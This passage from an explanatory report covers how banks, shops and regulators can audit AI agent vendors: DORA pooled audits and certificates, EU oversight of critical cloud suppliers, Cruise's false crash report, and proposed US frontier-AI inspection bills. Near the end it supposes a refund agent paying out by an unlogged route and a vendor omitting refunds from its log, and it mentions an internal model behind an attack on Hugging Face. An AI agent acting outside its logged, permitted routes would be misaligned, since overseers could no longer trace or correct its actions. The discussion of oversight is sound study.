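Banks that rent the same agent can organise a pooled audit, in which one team examines the vendor on behalf of several customers. This costs everyone less than separate inspections and gives smaller firms access to specialists they could not afford alone.

According to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, each firm's management remains responsible for choosing the auditor and setting the frequency, scope and method of these audits. The firm must also keep the right to request changes to the contract's audit clauses and to conduct its own audit. If a pooled audit tested the vendor's passwords but not refunds, the bank would still have to check the refunds.

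Certificates can also replace some inspections. The detailed rules are in Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1773, part of the DORA legislation that the law firm Elvinger Hoss (2025) has collected. For critical or important functions, a financial firm may use certificates and audit reports supplied by the vendor, such as a SOC 2 report, but it can't rely on them alone over time. Before relying on one, the firm has to be satisfied about several points:

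- The certificate or report covers the systems and controls that matter to the firm.
- It is up to date, and the firm has assessed what it contains.
- The certifier or auditor is competent and followed recognised standards.
- The work tested whether the important controls operated in practice.
- The firm can ask for a wider scope, and keeps its own right to audit.

These rules would have made it harder for a bank to accept one of the reports in the Delve case without opening it, but the bank might still have missed the copied results.

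### Direct oversight of the largest suppliers

A single bank has little influence over a company the size of Microsoft or Amazon. DORA therefore lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate some technology suppliers as critical to the whole financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each designated supplier has one of the three authorities as its Lead Overseer.

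The Lead Overseer can demand documents, question the supplier's representatives and take copies of records. Springlex's *Article 39 Inspections* lets it enter the supplier's business premises, including head offices and operation centres, and seal premises and records for as long as an inspection requires. The Overseer normally gives reasonable notice, but doesn't have to if a warning would make the inspection ineffective.

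If a supplier refuses to provide information or admit inspectors, the Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion would pay up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million in total. This gives suppliers a serious reason to comply, although one hiding something worth more could still choose to pay.

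The Lead Overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the host country's authorities do not object. After an inspection it can only make recommendations, which the supplier may decline to follow if it explains why. National regulators can then make banks stop using the supplier, but only as a last resort. An agent start-up would probably be too small to fall under this oversight, even if it ran its agent on a designated company's cloud.

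### Cruise's report to its regulator

Both European laws depend on vendors giving truthful answers. In 2023 the American robotaxi company Cruise misled a regulator by leaving something out. Cruise was in much the same position as an agent's vendor, since it ran the cars, held their video and sensor records, and wrote the account that regulators received.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also struck her. The robotaxi failed to detect that she was trapped underneath and pulled over, dragging her 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Its report covered the accident but omitted the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The company had also left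 the dragging out of a verbal summary, according to The Verge's *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*.

The car's own records showed the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said at the time that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the additional footage. The state took away Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, and the company temporarily stopped all its operations.

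In 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, fined Cruise $112,500 in a settlement over allegations of a cover-up. That September, NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, and CarPro reports that a consent order also required a plan for improving its crash reports. In November, Cruise admitted a criminal charge, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California describes in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* as providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

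Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company meets conditions. The agreement was for three years (Claims Journal, 2024). The conditions included cooperating with government inquiries, sending prosecutors annual reports and creating a safety compliance programme, according to RetailWire's *GM's Self-Driving Car Company Cruise Admits To Submitting False Report* (2024).

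The three fines came to about $2.1 million, which is not much for a General Motors company. Losing the permit probably hurt more, because it stopped the business. Few regulators of AI agents can make an equivalent threat, since most agents don't need a permit.

Cruise's omission was also unusually easy to expose, because a woman had been injured on a public street and several agencies were examining the crash. A wrongly issued refund is harder to expose because the customer who receives it has no reason to report it.

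### Proposals in the United States

American lawmakers have proposed going further than either European law by putting inspectors inside AI companies. As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law, and they concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, rather than every agent a shop or bank might rent.

The SAFE AI Act is the most far-reaching bill. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of it on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bill with two rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Politico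 reported that Anthropic has also pitched its own confidential draft to lawmakers, according to a summary in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Main power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model's release |
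| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No advanced model could be released without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of very serious harm |

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. That would cover internal models such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluators would work for the government, so the company would not choose them.

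Anthropic's draft would allow AI companies to pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators could still feel pressure to please a company in the hope of further work. If they found an imminent risk of the kinds the draft lists, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, even if the company disagreed. The investigators at OpenAI had no such duty under their agreement.

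The penalties could be large. An earlier FRONTIER Act proposed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a July summary from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026). SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies. That could encourage developers to keep better records, since they would find it hard to defend themselves without any, although a developer at fault might prefer not to have records.

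The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of it would take effect slowly. Hashim and colleagues point out that its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not arrive until the middle of 2028. The White House is moving faster. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

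### Using legal powers to find the 41st refund

A court order to hand over a vendor's log of 40 refunds doesn't add any refund missing from it. Legal powers are more useful for obtaining other evidence. An inspector at the bank's vendor could demand backups, records of who used the payment password, and engineers' messages, then question the people who wrote the recording software. Any of these might reveal the missing refund, and a vendor that wanted to hide it would have to keep all of them consistent.

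Penalties also make omissions riskier for vendors. Without them, a vendor that fails to mention a refund risks an angry customer. Once the AI Act's rules apply, the vendor of a high-risk agent could be fined for giving an authority an incomplete answer, even if every entry in the log were true. But somebody has to discover the omission first, and the regulator must know enough to ask and have staff who can understand the answer.

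Customers and regulators can only obtain records that exist. If the agent issued the refund by a route the vendor never logged, an authority could punish the vendor for poor logging and still not learn why the agent paid. The same problem arises if the vendor deletes its logs after six months, as the AI Act may allow, and a complaint comes in the seventh.

The shop can't invoke DORA, and its refund agent is not high-risk, so it has to negotiate its own rights. Its contract could copy DORA's wording on access, inspection, copies and cooperation. It could also add terms that the AI Act leaves open, such as requiring the vendor to record every tool call with its parameters, keep the records for longer than six months, and pay the shop for each refund missing from the log. A large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms for one small shop, but several shops could ask together and share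 the cost of an audit, as banks do.
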